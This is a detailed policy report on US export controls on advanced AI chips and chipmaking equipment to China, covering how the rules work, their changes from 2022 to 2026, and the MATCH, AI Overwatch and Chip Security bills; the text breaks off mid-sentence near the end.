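# Would a full embargo on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China work?

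## What would be cut off and how US export controls work

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Chinese companies can still buy some powerful chips under licence, as well as a good deal of chipmaking equipment and the repairs that keep it running. Much of this equipment and repair work comes from Dutch and Japanese firms, which follow their own governments' export rules. Some US legislators and analysts want a full embargo, meaning a ban on all sales of a class of goods to a whole country, which allows no licences and also binds foreign suppliers. The goods at issue are AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models, and chipmaking equipment, which US documents call semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or SME.

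### From design to data centre

Engineers at the US companies Nvidia and AMD and the Chinese electronics group Huawei design AI chips, using specialised software to lay out billions of transistors. Huawei's AI chips are called Ascend. US firms lead in most of this design work and in the software used for it. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The most important foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

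The factory, or fab, builds the chip on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, then clean and inspect the result, repeating the cycle dozens of times. The printing step, lithography, largely determines how small the features can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines pattern most layers of every modern chip. The best of them, DUV immersion machines, shine the light through water. With repeated exposures, a fab can use them to make chips close to the leading edge. The most advanced chips use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which a machine produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines and has never had permission to ship one to China.

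The United States and its allies hold their strongest position in chipmaking equipment. Five companies share 80 to 85% of the world market, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee by a former White House and State Department official who favours tighter controls. Three are American (Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research), and the others are ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. McGuire puts the US and allied share of the most advanced tools at 100%. Equipment also accounts for 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, so a buyer who cannot get it has little reason to build the rest.

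Chinese toolmakers do better further down. McGuire gives them 14% of their home market in 2023. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from a Washington think tank, has the share rising from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, with the gains probably in equipment for older kinds of chip. China's leading foundry, SMIC, runs the country's largest production line for chips of the 7-nanometre generation. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations.)

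A processor needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) leads the Chinese effort to catch up. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates the most demanding packaging, though China also has large packaging firms. Packaging offers a partial way around the controls, because designers can combine several older chips to approach the performance of a newer one.

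The last stage is the data centre, where thousands of AI chips work together. US companies own many of the largest data centres. The chips don't have to be in the same country as their users. Chinese firms have rented computing power in Southeast Asia over a network, an arrangement called remote access.

### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It keeps a list of sensitive goods, and a company that wants to export one of them to a restricted destination must apply for a licence. The outcome depends heavily on which review policy applies. Under a policy of denial, BIS refuses. Under a presumption of denial, it starts from refusal but may be persuaded. Under case-by-case review, it starts with no presumption either way. In practice, BIS has approved sales under a presumption of denial, even to blacklisted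 firms (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2026).

BIS can aim a control at a buyer or at a country. The Entity List names organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence, and the terms vary by organisation. SMIC's original terms restricted technology for chips at 10 nanometres and below but left 14-nanometre technology to case-by-case review. Listing by name also gives companies a reason to reorganise. Huawei sold its Honor business in 2020, reportedly along with some research teams and technology, and BIS never listed Honor. CXMT is not on the list and can buy US equipment.

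In September 2025 BIS tried to close part of this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with Beijing, and the Congressional Research Service gives the current end of the suspension as 10 January 2027.

A countrywide control avoids the problem by restricting sales to anyone in China, whatever the company's name or ownership. BIS already applies such controls to AI chips above set performance levels, HBM and listed tools for advanced production. Other controls depend on what the buyer does. No US tool, however old, may go to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, and US engineers may not service the machines there.

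US export controls apply to foreign-made goods in two ways. The first depends on how much of a product's value comes from controlled US parts. If their share exceeds a set limit, called the de minimis threshold, the product needs a US licence. The threshold for China is usually 25%, so a Japanese machine with 20% US content would not need a licence under this rule. In December 2024, BIS cut the threshold to zero for some chipmaking equipment, so a single US chip inside such a machine is now enough to require a licence.

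Companies do misapply the de minimis test. After a customer went onto the Entity List, Applied Materials moved assembly and testing of some machines to South Korea and treated them as Korean goods subject to the test. BIS treated them as American goods, to which the test does not apply. The company paid about $252 million, twice the value of the sales and the most the law allows, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

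The other route is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. BIS applied the rule to Bosch in June 2026. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had made sensors and software in plants whose major components derived from US technology, and Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users. According to Miller & Chevalier, the products therefore needed American licences, and BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million.

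Every advanced fab uses US tools, so a broad version of this rule could reach almost any advanced chip or chipmaking machine in the world. McGuire notes that the Biden administration could have banned any equipment containing US technology, which would have stopped nearly all sales to China from any country. It instead made a political choice to write narrower rules, exempt key allies from the extraterritorial ones, and ask the Dutch and Japanese governments to write their own controls.

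Those controls are looser. Both countries allow some DUV machines to be exported to China, and neither bars older tools from advanced Chinese fabs. The Netherlands requires ASML to obtain licences to service its more advanced DUV machines in China, but it can grant them. McGuire testified in November 2025 that allied firms still kept staff on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities.

### The controls from October 2022 to December 2026

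Before 2022 Washington mostly restricted individual Chinese firms, especially Huawei, and tried to keep China a couple of generations behind. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, announced a different goal of keeping "as large of a lead as possible". The rule that followed on 7 October 2022 covered advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later revised that rule.

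Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the restricted A100 and H100 redesigned for China. They kept most of the originals' performance but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second, down from 600. To catch them, BIS began in October 2023 to test chips on total processing performance and on how high that performance is relative to the chip's area. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia then built the H20 to fit under the new limits.

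BIS made the next large expansion in December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US authority over foreign-made equipment and was accompanied by countrywide controls on HBM and 140 additions to the Entity List. However, its strictest equipment provisions apply to only 16 named Chinese entities. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule.

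Policy on individual chips then reversed more than once. In April 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20 and at first refused to grant one. In August it approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government. In November it reportedly refused a licence for the B30, a cut-down chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, if the government received 25%.

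BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into regulation on 15 January. It moved chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. By Nvidia's published specifications, an H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800 and a Blackwell B200 about 36,000, so the processing threshold falls between the two generations. Exporters must certify that US customers will face no delays. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States.

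TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them to the United States. An independent laboratory then tests a sample, and the government collects a 25% import tariff before the chips may leave for China. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress examine whether the government can legally take such a share, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a statute bars BIS from charging for licences.

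Licence approvals were a poor guide to deliveries. Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). On 14 July the head of BIS told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then Beijing had become the main obstacle. China runs its own approval process for imports of advanced chips, and it did not begin admitting H200s until August, and then only in limited numbers (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

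Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The company disclosed the halt on 17 November, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was briefly out of office. He returned later that month and could reverse the halt, since it was the company's own decision. An estimated 600,000 H200s were meanwhile in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. A US ban on this one chip would therefore at first have taken away rather little that Beijing was willing to accept.

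Also in November, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and issued a narrower rule on remote access.

As of early December 2026, Chinese buyers can generally apply for H200-class and weaker AI chips, with no assurance of a licence. Blackwell chips remain off limits. BIS (2026) reaffirmed in guidance dated 31 May that the licence requirement applies to firms headquartered in China wherever they operate. Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card released in September, may fall in a grey area between the performance limits and the restrictions on use. Chinese firms have reportedly ordered up to three million of these cards.

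China may buy many materials, tools for making older generations of chips, and certain DUV machines from ASML and its Japanese competitors. It may not buy EUV machines or the other tools under countrywide control, and its advanced fabs may not buy any US equipment.

### Four rungs

Proposals to go further than the current controls differ widely in what they would ban, so evidence about one may not apply to another. It helps to rank them from least to most restrictive, with each step including all the bans in the previous ones.

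| Rung | What the ban adds | What China could still obtain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most powerful AI chips, from the H200 up, with no licences | Weaker AI chips; equipment outside today's controls |
| 2 | All AI chips, including the H20 and workstation cards suited to AI | Equipment to make its own AI chips |
| 3 | New US chipmaking equipment of every kind, for the whole country | Foreign suppliers' equipment; parts and servicing for installed machines |
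| 4 | Parts, servicing and foreign suppliers' goods | What it makes, has stockpiled or can smuggle |

Rung 1 tightens present policy but is not a full embargo, because China could still buy weaker AI chips. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, proposes roughly this level of control. Rung 2 is a full embargo on AI chips, provided BIS also enforces it against foreign sellers. BIS has the legal means to do so, because the November rule kept the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under either rung, stopping Chinese companies from renting chips abroad would take a separate rule.

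Rung 3 falls short of an equipment embargo because ASML and Tokyo Electron could go on selling, and the machines already in China would go on working. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think-tank report in favour of countrywide denial, counts several hundred DUV machines in China and estimates that they will be able to print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. The die figure is a projection of capacity, and dies still need memory and packaging before they become AI chips. Still, if it is roughly right, banning only new machines would leave China with substantial production for as long as it could keep the old ones running.

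Only rung 4 is a full embargo on both chips and equipment. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines going without ASML's servicing. If so, cutting off parts and repairs would have the earliest effect of any measure on the ladder. Rung 4 would also require the most from other governments. The MATCH Act, a 2026 bill, moves in this direction. The consultancy Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* describes it as using the Foreign Direct Product Rule to make allies adopt comparable controls. Many proposals cover only tools capable of advanced production, which puts them somewhere between rungs 3 and 4.

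### What "effective" could mean

People who disagree about whether the controls work are often judging them against different aims. Officials and advocates have given at least five, and an embargo could serve one while undermining another.

The most direct aim of an embargo is to delay Chinese chip production. Success is measured by how many good advanced chips China makes, and how much later it makes them than it would have without the ban. Rising output each year does not show failure, since China might otherwise have made even more. A second aim is to limit Chinese AI, and chips are only one input to that. Developers can rent computing power abroad, use smuggled hardware or get more out of each chip, so an embargo might cut the supply of chips sharply and hold back AI models much less.

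Denying military use is difficult because a weapons programme may need only a small fraction of the chips that a commercial AI company does, so a ban that leaks a few per cent could leave it fully supplied. US officials also argue that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which turns commercial technology to military ends, makes it hard to block military buyers without blocking commercial ones. Their argument supports countrywide controls, but it doesn't show that such controls would keep small quantities out.

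The controls both help and hinder the aim of preserving US and allied firms' lead. They keep technology from Chinese competitors, but they also give those competitors a home market. CSIS argues that the main effect so far has been to push Chinese buyers towards domestic chips and tools that they had long avoided. It is hard to say how much of this shift the controls caused, because Beijing was pressing for self-sufficiency well before 2022. A ban that deprived China of three years of production but then left it with a complete equipment industry would achieve the first aim without preserving the firms' lead.

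The last aim is to signal resolve to Beijing and to allies that Washington wants to follow its lead. Whether a measure signals resolve is a separate question from whether it stops shipments. Washington suggested that its controls were negotiable when it suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for a Chinese concession, and again when it licensed the H200 for a share of the revenue. According to the Congressional Research Service, several former US officials objected because earlier administrations had refused to bargain over the controls.

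## What the bills and rules would ban

Congress is considering three bills that would tighten the controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act would restrict equipment and press allied countries to do the same. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of AI chips, and the Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. On 8 December 2026, House and Senate leaders released texts of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, that include all three. As of 9 December neither chamber had voted on those texts, so none of this was law yet.

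Even if all three pass, they won't create a full embargo. MATCH comes closest, and only for certain Chinese factories.

### How the bills reached the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) dates the AI Overwatch Act to 19 December 2025, eleven days after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The committee approved the act 42–2 on 21 January 2026 and the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports both bills. Members introduced MATCH in April, and the committee approved a looser version 36–8 on 22 April.

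Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching a measure to it can help one that might stall alone. In July the managers of the Senate's defence bill added all three chip bills to a package of amendments, according to *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* (Rocco). Democrats then blocked debate on the whole bill over its cost and the war in Iran. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). By August, Semafor reported, the chip bills also faced opposition from the White House. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

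The two chambers released separate drafts with identical export-control language, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). That language therefore seems unlikely to change before a final vote. The larger bill could still stall, and it would need President Trump's signature.

### The MATCH Act in its several versions

Current US rules keep listed advanced tools out of the whole of China, but for older tools much depends on the buyer. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as members first introduced it, would have removed much of that distinction. It would have denied four kinds of machine to the whole country "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics":

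- DUV immersion lithography machines;
- cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures and matter most for flash memory;
- tools that make the vertical connections through stacked chips such as HBM;
- tools that deposit cobalt, a metal found in very fine wiring.

Overlay is how precisely a lithography machine lines up one layer of a chip with the next. Current controls use it to separate the immersion machines that China may buy from those it may not. Without that distinction, the ban would also cover the older machines.

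For certain factories, the original bill went much further and covered nearly every piece of equipment with a US connection. These were factories that made advanced chips in China, and factories of any kind that belonged to SMIC, CXMT, the flash-memory maker YMTC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong or any Chinese toolmaker. Joint ventures and research agreements with these firms also counted, as did past ownership, so a plant that Huawei had sold would have stayed under the ban. That would have closed the kind of gap that the sale of Honor exposed. The definitions later in the bill have legal force, while the opening section, which names 15 Chinese companies, only states the opinion of Congress.

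Both the countrywide ban and the factory ban extended to servicing, under a policy of denial. The bill defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting over a network. A Chinese fab would have had to keep its machines running without any help from the manufacturer, even by phone.

The committee's replacement text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), loosened most of these terms. It changed denial to a presumption of denial, which leaves room for approvals. It dropped the provisions on joint ventures and past ownership, and it no longer named Huawei or Hua Hong. A Huawei plant that makes advanced chips would still be covered, but a Hua Hong plant that makes only older ones would not. SMIC, CXMT and YMTC remained covered through a cross-reference to an earlier law on federal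 purchasing, but only if US restrictions on the buyer or its use of the goods already applied on 1 January 2026. That condition could exclude CXMT, which is not on the Entity List, and its factories would then be covered only if they met the rules on advanced production.

MATCH also kept its provisions on Chinese toolmakers. They get less attention than the lithography ban, but they would cut off parts as well as whole machines. Chinese companies trying to replace Applied Materials or ASML often need foreign components. Under the committee text, officials would have to consider controls on several of these, including lasers, optics, radio-frequency power generators and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place.

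The committee text keeps the lithography ban, but it now cites an entry in the US control list, 3B993.f.1, instead of naming immersion machines, and it disregards one of the entry's parameters. That parameter appears to be the overlay limit, in which case the ban still covers immersion machines of any precision. The text no longer names cryogenic etch tools, so it would cover them only if they fall under another cited entry or officials add them.

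The committee version is less clear about servicing. Its main provision requires a licence but doesn't specify how BIS should review applications. A later provision requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". If this refers to the presumption of denial in the paragraph before it, the committee version is nearly as strict as the original. If it means only that the United States and its allies must treat applications alike, they could approve repairs routinely. Which reading BIS adopts matters because restricting servicing may be the quickest way to affect Chinese production.

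| | As introduced | Committee text, 22 April | Defence bill, 8 December, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days |
| Sales of listed tools | Denial | Presumption of denial | No US technology in several key tools |
| Servicing | Denial | Licence | Licence |
| Existing foreign-owned fabs in China | Exempt, with exceptions | Exempt | Exempt |
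| Expiry | Five years | Five years | Five years |

In June Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, offered another version as an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026) kept the 240-day deadline but shortened the minimum list of tools. Earlier versions had automatically included all equipment already subject to specified kinds of countrywide licensing. The June text kept only the cited entries in the control list and required officials to consult allies about additions. It also let officials keep their certifications to Congress confidential, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether an ally had aligned.

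However, the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), also from June, describes a bill with the 150-day deadline, and the negotiators used that deadline in December. This makes the December text tougher than the committee's in at least one respect. In Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), McGuire calls the December text softer than the original but still expects it to require a ban on US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy.

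### How foreign suppliers would be compelled

Under the MATCH Act, officials from Commerce and State would first list the tools and factories to control, in coordination with Defense and Energy. They would have 90 days from enactment, or 60 in the original version. The list would include the tools that the bill specifies, plus any other tool if no "country of concern" makes a comparable one in high volume. The countries of concern include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

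This test keeps the ban from covering products that Chinese companies can already supply. The original version compared Chinese and foreign tools as of the day the law took effect. The committee removed that date and kept an annual review, so a tool could come off the list after a Chinese breakthrough. Tools on the bill's minimum list would stay there even if China learned to make them.

As soon as the bill became law, US officials would begin asking each supplier country for a countrywide control on the listed tools and for restrictions on sales to the listed factories and servicing there. Allies wouldn't have to copy the American rules, because the bill allows other measures with "the same practical effect". Under the committee text, officials would tell Congress after 120 days which governments had not yet agreed.

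At the deadline, officials would have to certify that every supplier country had aligned or tell Congress which had not. If President Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026, a 150-day period would end on 30 May 2027 and a 240-day period on 28 August. Both House versions allow one extension for an ally that is taking concrete steps, if officials find that the delay would serve national security despite the risk of Chinese stockpiling. The original version allows a longer extension than the committee's version, but its overall limit is shorter, at 240 days rather than 300.

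Commerce would then apply US rules to companies in any country that had not aligned. The bill would cover their products in three ways. Two extend powers that BIS already uses: the Foreign Direct Product Rule and the de minimis test, whose threshold would be set at zero.

The remaining route is the widest, covering any foreign product that contains a chip "presumptively" designed or made with US technology, software or equipment. A modern chipmaking machine contains many chips, so a Japanese toolmaker could remove every American part and still fall under the rule unless it could show that the machine's chips were designed and made without US technology, software or equipment.

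Commerce could also restrict components. For example, ASML's DUV light sources come from its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer. Commerce could forbid their use in machines for China without claiming authority over the whole machine. The committee text cites existing prohibitions on dealing in goods after an export violation, which BIS could use against a company that services a machine.

The chief executives of the affected companies would each get a letter setting out the rules and the penalties for breaking them. Companies would face the punishment if an allied government refused to meet MATCH's requirements. If an ally later aligned its controls with those of the US, officials could lift the US rules for its exports. If the ally then weakened its controls, officials would have to reimpose the US rules within 60 days of finding that it had.

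One provision in the committee text could limit all of this. Under it, nothing in the Act directs officials to adopt unilateral controls where allies' controls lack the same practical effect. The provision is meant to protect American toolmakers from losing sales to foreign rivals, but the text also requires Commerce to tighten the rules for US tools by the deadline. If ASML or Tokyo Electron found a way to keep selling to China, a reluctant administration might cite the provision as a reason not to tighten the rules on American firms.

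### A scanner bound for China

Dutch rules still allow ASML to sell an older model of DUV immersion scanner in China. A scanner is a lithography machine that prints by sweeping the pattern across the wafer. One of these scanners could go to SMIC, to a Chinese fab that is not on the Entity List and makes only older chips, or to a foreign-owned fab such as SK Hynix's memory plant in Wuxi.

| Buyer | Today | MATCH as introduced | Committee text | December text, as reported |
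|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Sale possible under Dutch rules | No sale or servicing | Presumption against sale if the Dutch align; US prohibition if they don't; licence for servicing | No sale if the final list includes the scanner; licence for servicing |
| Unlisted Chinese fab | Sale possible under Dutch rules | No sale or servicing | Presumption against sale; licence for servicing | No sale if the final list includes the scanner; licence for servicing |
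| SK Hynix in Wuxi | Sale possible under Dutch rules | Sale possible, unless ties to a listed firm bring the fab under the ban | Sale possible | Sale possible |

Under today's rules, the Dutch government largely decides each case, because the United States exempted the Netherlands from its extraterritorial rules. ASML may need a Dutch licence for some models.

An unlisted fab with no known link to SMIC can buy the scanner now. Either House text would impose a countrywide control, so the fab would face the same obstacle as SMIC. BIS would no longer have to work out whether the fab was really making older chips or who might end up with the machine.

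The committee text would exempt an SK Hynix plant only if it existed when the law took effect and a foreign company still owned and ran it. A new foreign-owned fab would get no exemption, and an existing one would lose its exemption if sold to a Chinese buyer. The original text would also have applied the factory ban to any foreign-owned fab that had ever made chips at Huawei's direction, even if it otherwise qualified for the exemption.

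The December column is uncertain because neither McGuire nor Stan names the tools on the final list. An immersion scanner is an obvious candidate for the critical tools McGuire has in mind, and it is the machine MATCH's supporters have focused on.

On the four-rung ladder, MATCH falls between rungs 3 and 4. The original bill came close to rung 4 for SMIC and the other listed fabs, since it would have cut them off from new equipment, parts, servicing and foreign suppliers. For the rest of China, it covered only the tools that Chinese companies can't yet match, so unlisted fabs could still have bought many ordinary machines. The committee text is further from rung 4 because it permits licences and may permit servicing. The reported December text may also permit servicing, and it exempts foreign-owned fabs. All versions expire after five years, although Commerce could probably keep many of the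 restrictions under its general export-control powers.

### The AI Overwatch Act

AI Overwatch began as an attempt to give Congress the kind of oversight over chip exports that it has over arms sales. The president notifies Congress of a large arms sale, and Congress can pass a resolution to block it. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes the January version as giving Congress ultimate control over exports of powerful data-centre chips, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

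PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act* notes that the House bill also covers products containing such chips, except those neither designed nor marketed for data centres. This exception might let through a workstation card such as Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500. A policy committee could change the performance limits by majority vote 18 months after Commerce sent Congress a strategy on Chinese access to chips.

The Senate version put more weight on conditions for granting licences. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), it would prohibit exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months. Before licensing weaker chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce US supply, divert foundry capacity, break existing rules on buyers and uses, or help unauthorised parties get remote access. Each export would need its own licence.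 Banks's summary does not mention a power to block individual sales, so this version may give Congress more information about sales than control over them.

An earlier draft had set the ban at two years, according to a press report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) republished. The December text appears to keep the ban at 18 months. Stan reports that the text orders Commerce to refuse licences for the most powerful chips to companies in China and other countries of concern. Shepardson and Freifeld report McGuire as saying that this would stop exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

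If the ban started at the end of 2026, it would last until about the middle of 2028. During that time the president could not allow Blackwell exports to China, as he did with the H200. This is probably the bill's most important legal effect. But "Blackwell" here is shorthand for a level of performance. Banks says the bill would write the limits of January's H200 rule into law. If it uses the same thresholds, Nvidia could still seek licences for a cut-down Blackwell chip that fell below them.

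The bill therefore falls slightly short of rung 1, which would also ban the H200, and much further short of rung 2, because China could still apply for weaker AI chips too. Current policy already blocks sales of Blackwell chips to China, so for now the ban would make that restriction harder to reverse but wouldn't stop any current sales. Together, the December measures would restrict chipmaking tools more tightly than finished chips.

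### Smuggling and remote access

The Chip Security Act doesn't ban any sale. The committee's version would require advanced AI chips to include technology that verifies their location. The December version, as Stan describes it, gives Commerce a year to require proof that smugglers have not diverted chips sold abroad, and audits as well as location checks would count as proof. An audit would probably be easier for companies to arrange, but it shows where a chip is only on the day of the inspection. The Act has no rung of its own, but a ban at rung 1 or 2 would need something like it to deal with chips that reach China through other countries.

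Remote access is harder to control under export law because the chip never enters China. BIS has traditionally treated the sale of computing time as a service rather than an export. It issued its current rule on remote access on 16 November 2026 and can change it without an act of Congress.

The defence bill would limit that freedom. According to McGuire, it would make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips. The effect would depend on which chips and customers the requirement covered and on how BIS reviewed applications. For instance, a rule that covered only large AI training jobs would leave Chinese companies free to rent chips for running finished models. No rung of the ladder includes a rule on remote access.

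### Commerce's own action and broader bills

Commerce can restrict many sales without a new law. In April 2026, while the House was working on MATCH, it restricted supplies to Chinese chipmakers on its own authority. Such orders can take effect quickly, particularly when BIS writes directly to suppliers to say that an export now needs a licence. But an order to American suppliers about particular buyers falls below rung 3, which covers every buyer in China. Commerce can also reverse such an order just as quickly, as it did with the H20 in 2025.

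The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in 2025, would have restricted exports less than any rung on the ladder. It would have required sellers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting them to China. Banks's office says the administration put the act's core principles into the H200 rule.

Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a much broader separation in January 2025. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have prohibited trade in AI technology between the two countries. It would also have stopped American companies from investing in Chinese AI and from doing AI research in China or with Chinese partners. None of the rungs covers research or investment. But Hawley's bill mainly restricted Americans and had no process like MATCH's for binding ASML and Tokyo Electron, so on equipment it would have fallen well short of rung 4.

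## Who is pushing for an embargo and who resists it

Most backers of the chip bills want something short of a full embargo. They agree that China should not get the best AI chips or the machines that make them. They disagree about whether Nvidia may keep selling weaker chips, how hard to press allies, and whether a president should be free to trade the controls for something else.

### The legislators

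Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act with ten original cosponsors, five from each party, according to his office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). The cosponsors included John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and Bill Huizenga, who chairs the subcommittee that oversees export controls. In the Senate, Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim led the bill, with Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Idaho Republican Jim Risch.

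The sponsors give overlapping reasons. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), published by his office, Senator Pete Ricketts complains that Beijing uses front companies to get around bans on named buyers, and that American rules are stricter than those of allies, which he says "puts American companies last". Kim puts more weight on diplomacy and wants Congress to show the world that the controls are "enduring", which is the signalling aim. He also argues that restricting chips won't be enough if China gains the means to make its own. Moolenaar adds an industrial aim, which is for the next decade of chipmaking growth to happen in the United States and allied countries.

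Some sponsors also have a local interest. Micron has its headquarters in Idaho and is building a large memory plant in the New York district of John Mannion, a Democratic cosponsor. The bill would restrict equipment for CXMT and YMTC, two of Micron's Chinese competitors. This helps explain why a bill that costs American toolmakers sales can appeal to members from chipmaking states, though their security argument may also be sincere.

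Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has focused on finished chips as the lead senator on AI Overwatch. In June 2026 he and Kim also urged the administration to get tougher on contract chipmakers such as TSMC, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senators Urge Tightening of Rules on Chip Contract Manufacturers* (2026). They worried about Chinese companies getting advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad. BIS had just clarified that such sales need a licence, but a front company can hide the Chinese parent that triggers the requirement.

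Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, focus much of their argument on who should decide export policy. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, Schumer accused Trump of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Warren said that Congress should set the policy by law, instead of leaving it to talks with Beijing that include technology executives. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, replied that Democrats had stood by while the Biden administration let critical technologies go abroad, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports. Biden's officials did allow Nvidia to sell some chips to China, but Schumer's complaint is about bargaining over the controls, and someone could share it while still favouring licences for weaker chips.

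Democrats were not united on MATCH. Senator Ruben Gallego said in early December that the bill was too broad and needed amending, and that Congress might have to put it off until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support to keep restricting advanced chip technology. Congressional leaders put a softer version of MATCH in the defence bill on the day that report appeared.

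### McGuire's case for countrywide controls

The fullest argument for going further is Chris McGuire's November 2025 testimony. He is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that takes no institutional position on policy.

McGuire argues that a ban on chips depends on a ban on equipment, because Washington can deny China advanced chips only until China can make them itself. Equipment is also unusually hard to copy. He estimates that a fab with only Chinese tools could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. This could hold even if Chinese firms do well at etching or cleaning, because the weakest tool in the line limits the whole fab. He also cites a forecast by ASML's chief executive that China will need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines.

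He also argues that the existing controls have worked, though not well enough. In 2019 China's best processor production was two generations behind the leaders, and by his count it is now three behind. This compares China before and after the controls, so it doesn't show how far behind China would have been without them.

McGuire also argues that controls naming individual buyers are weak. Some Huawei-affiliated fabs are not on the Entity List, even though they stand across the street from fabs that are. SMIC publicly describes some new sites as 28-nanometre plants, but McGuire says the evidence points to more advanced work there. Some listed SMIC subsidiaries also face easier licence terms than their parent. A machine that legally enters China for one of these buyers may end up with another, whereas a countrywide control would stop it at the border.

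He proposes two such controls, both under a policy of denial:

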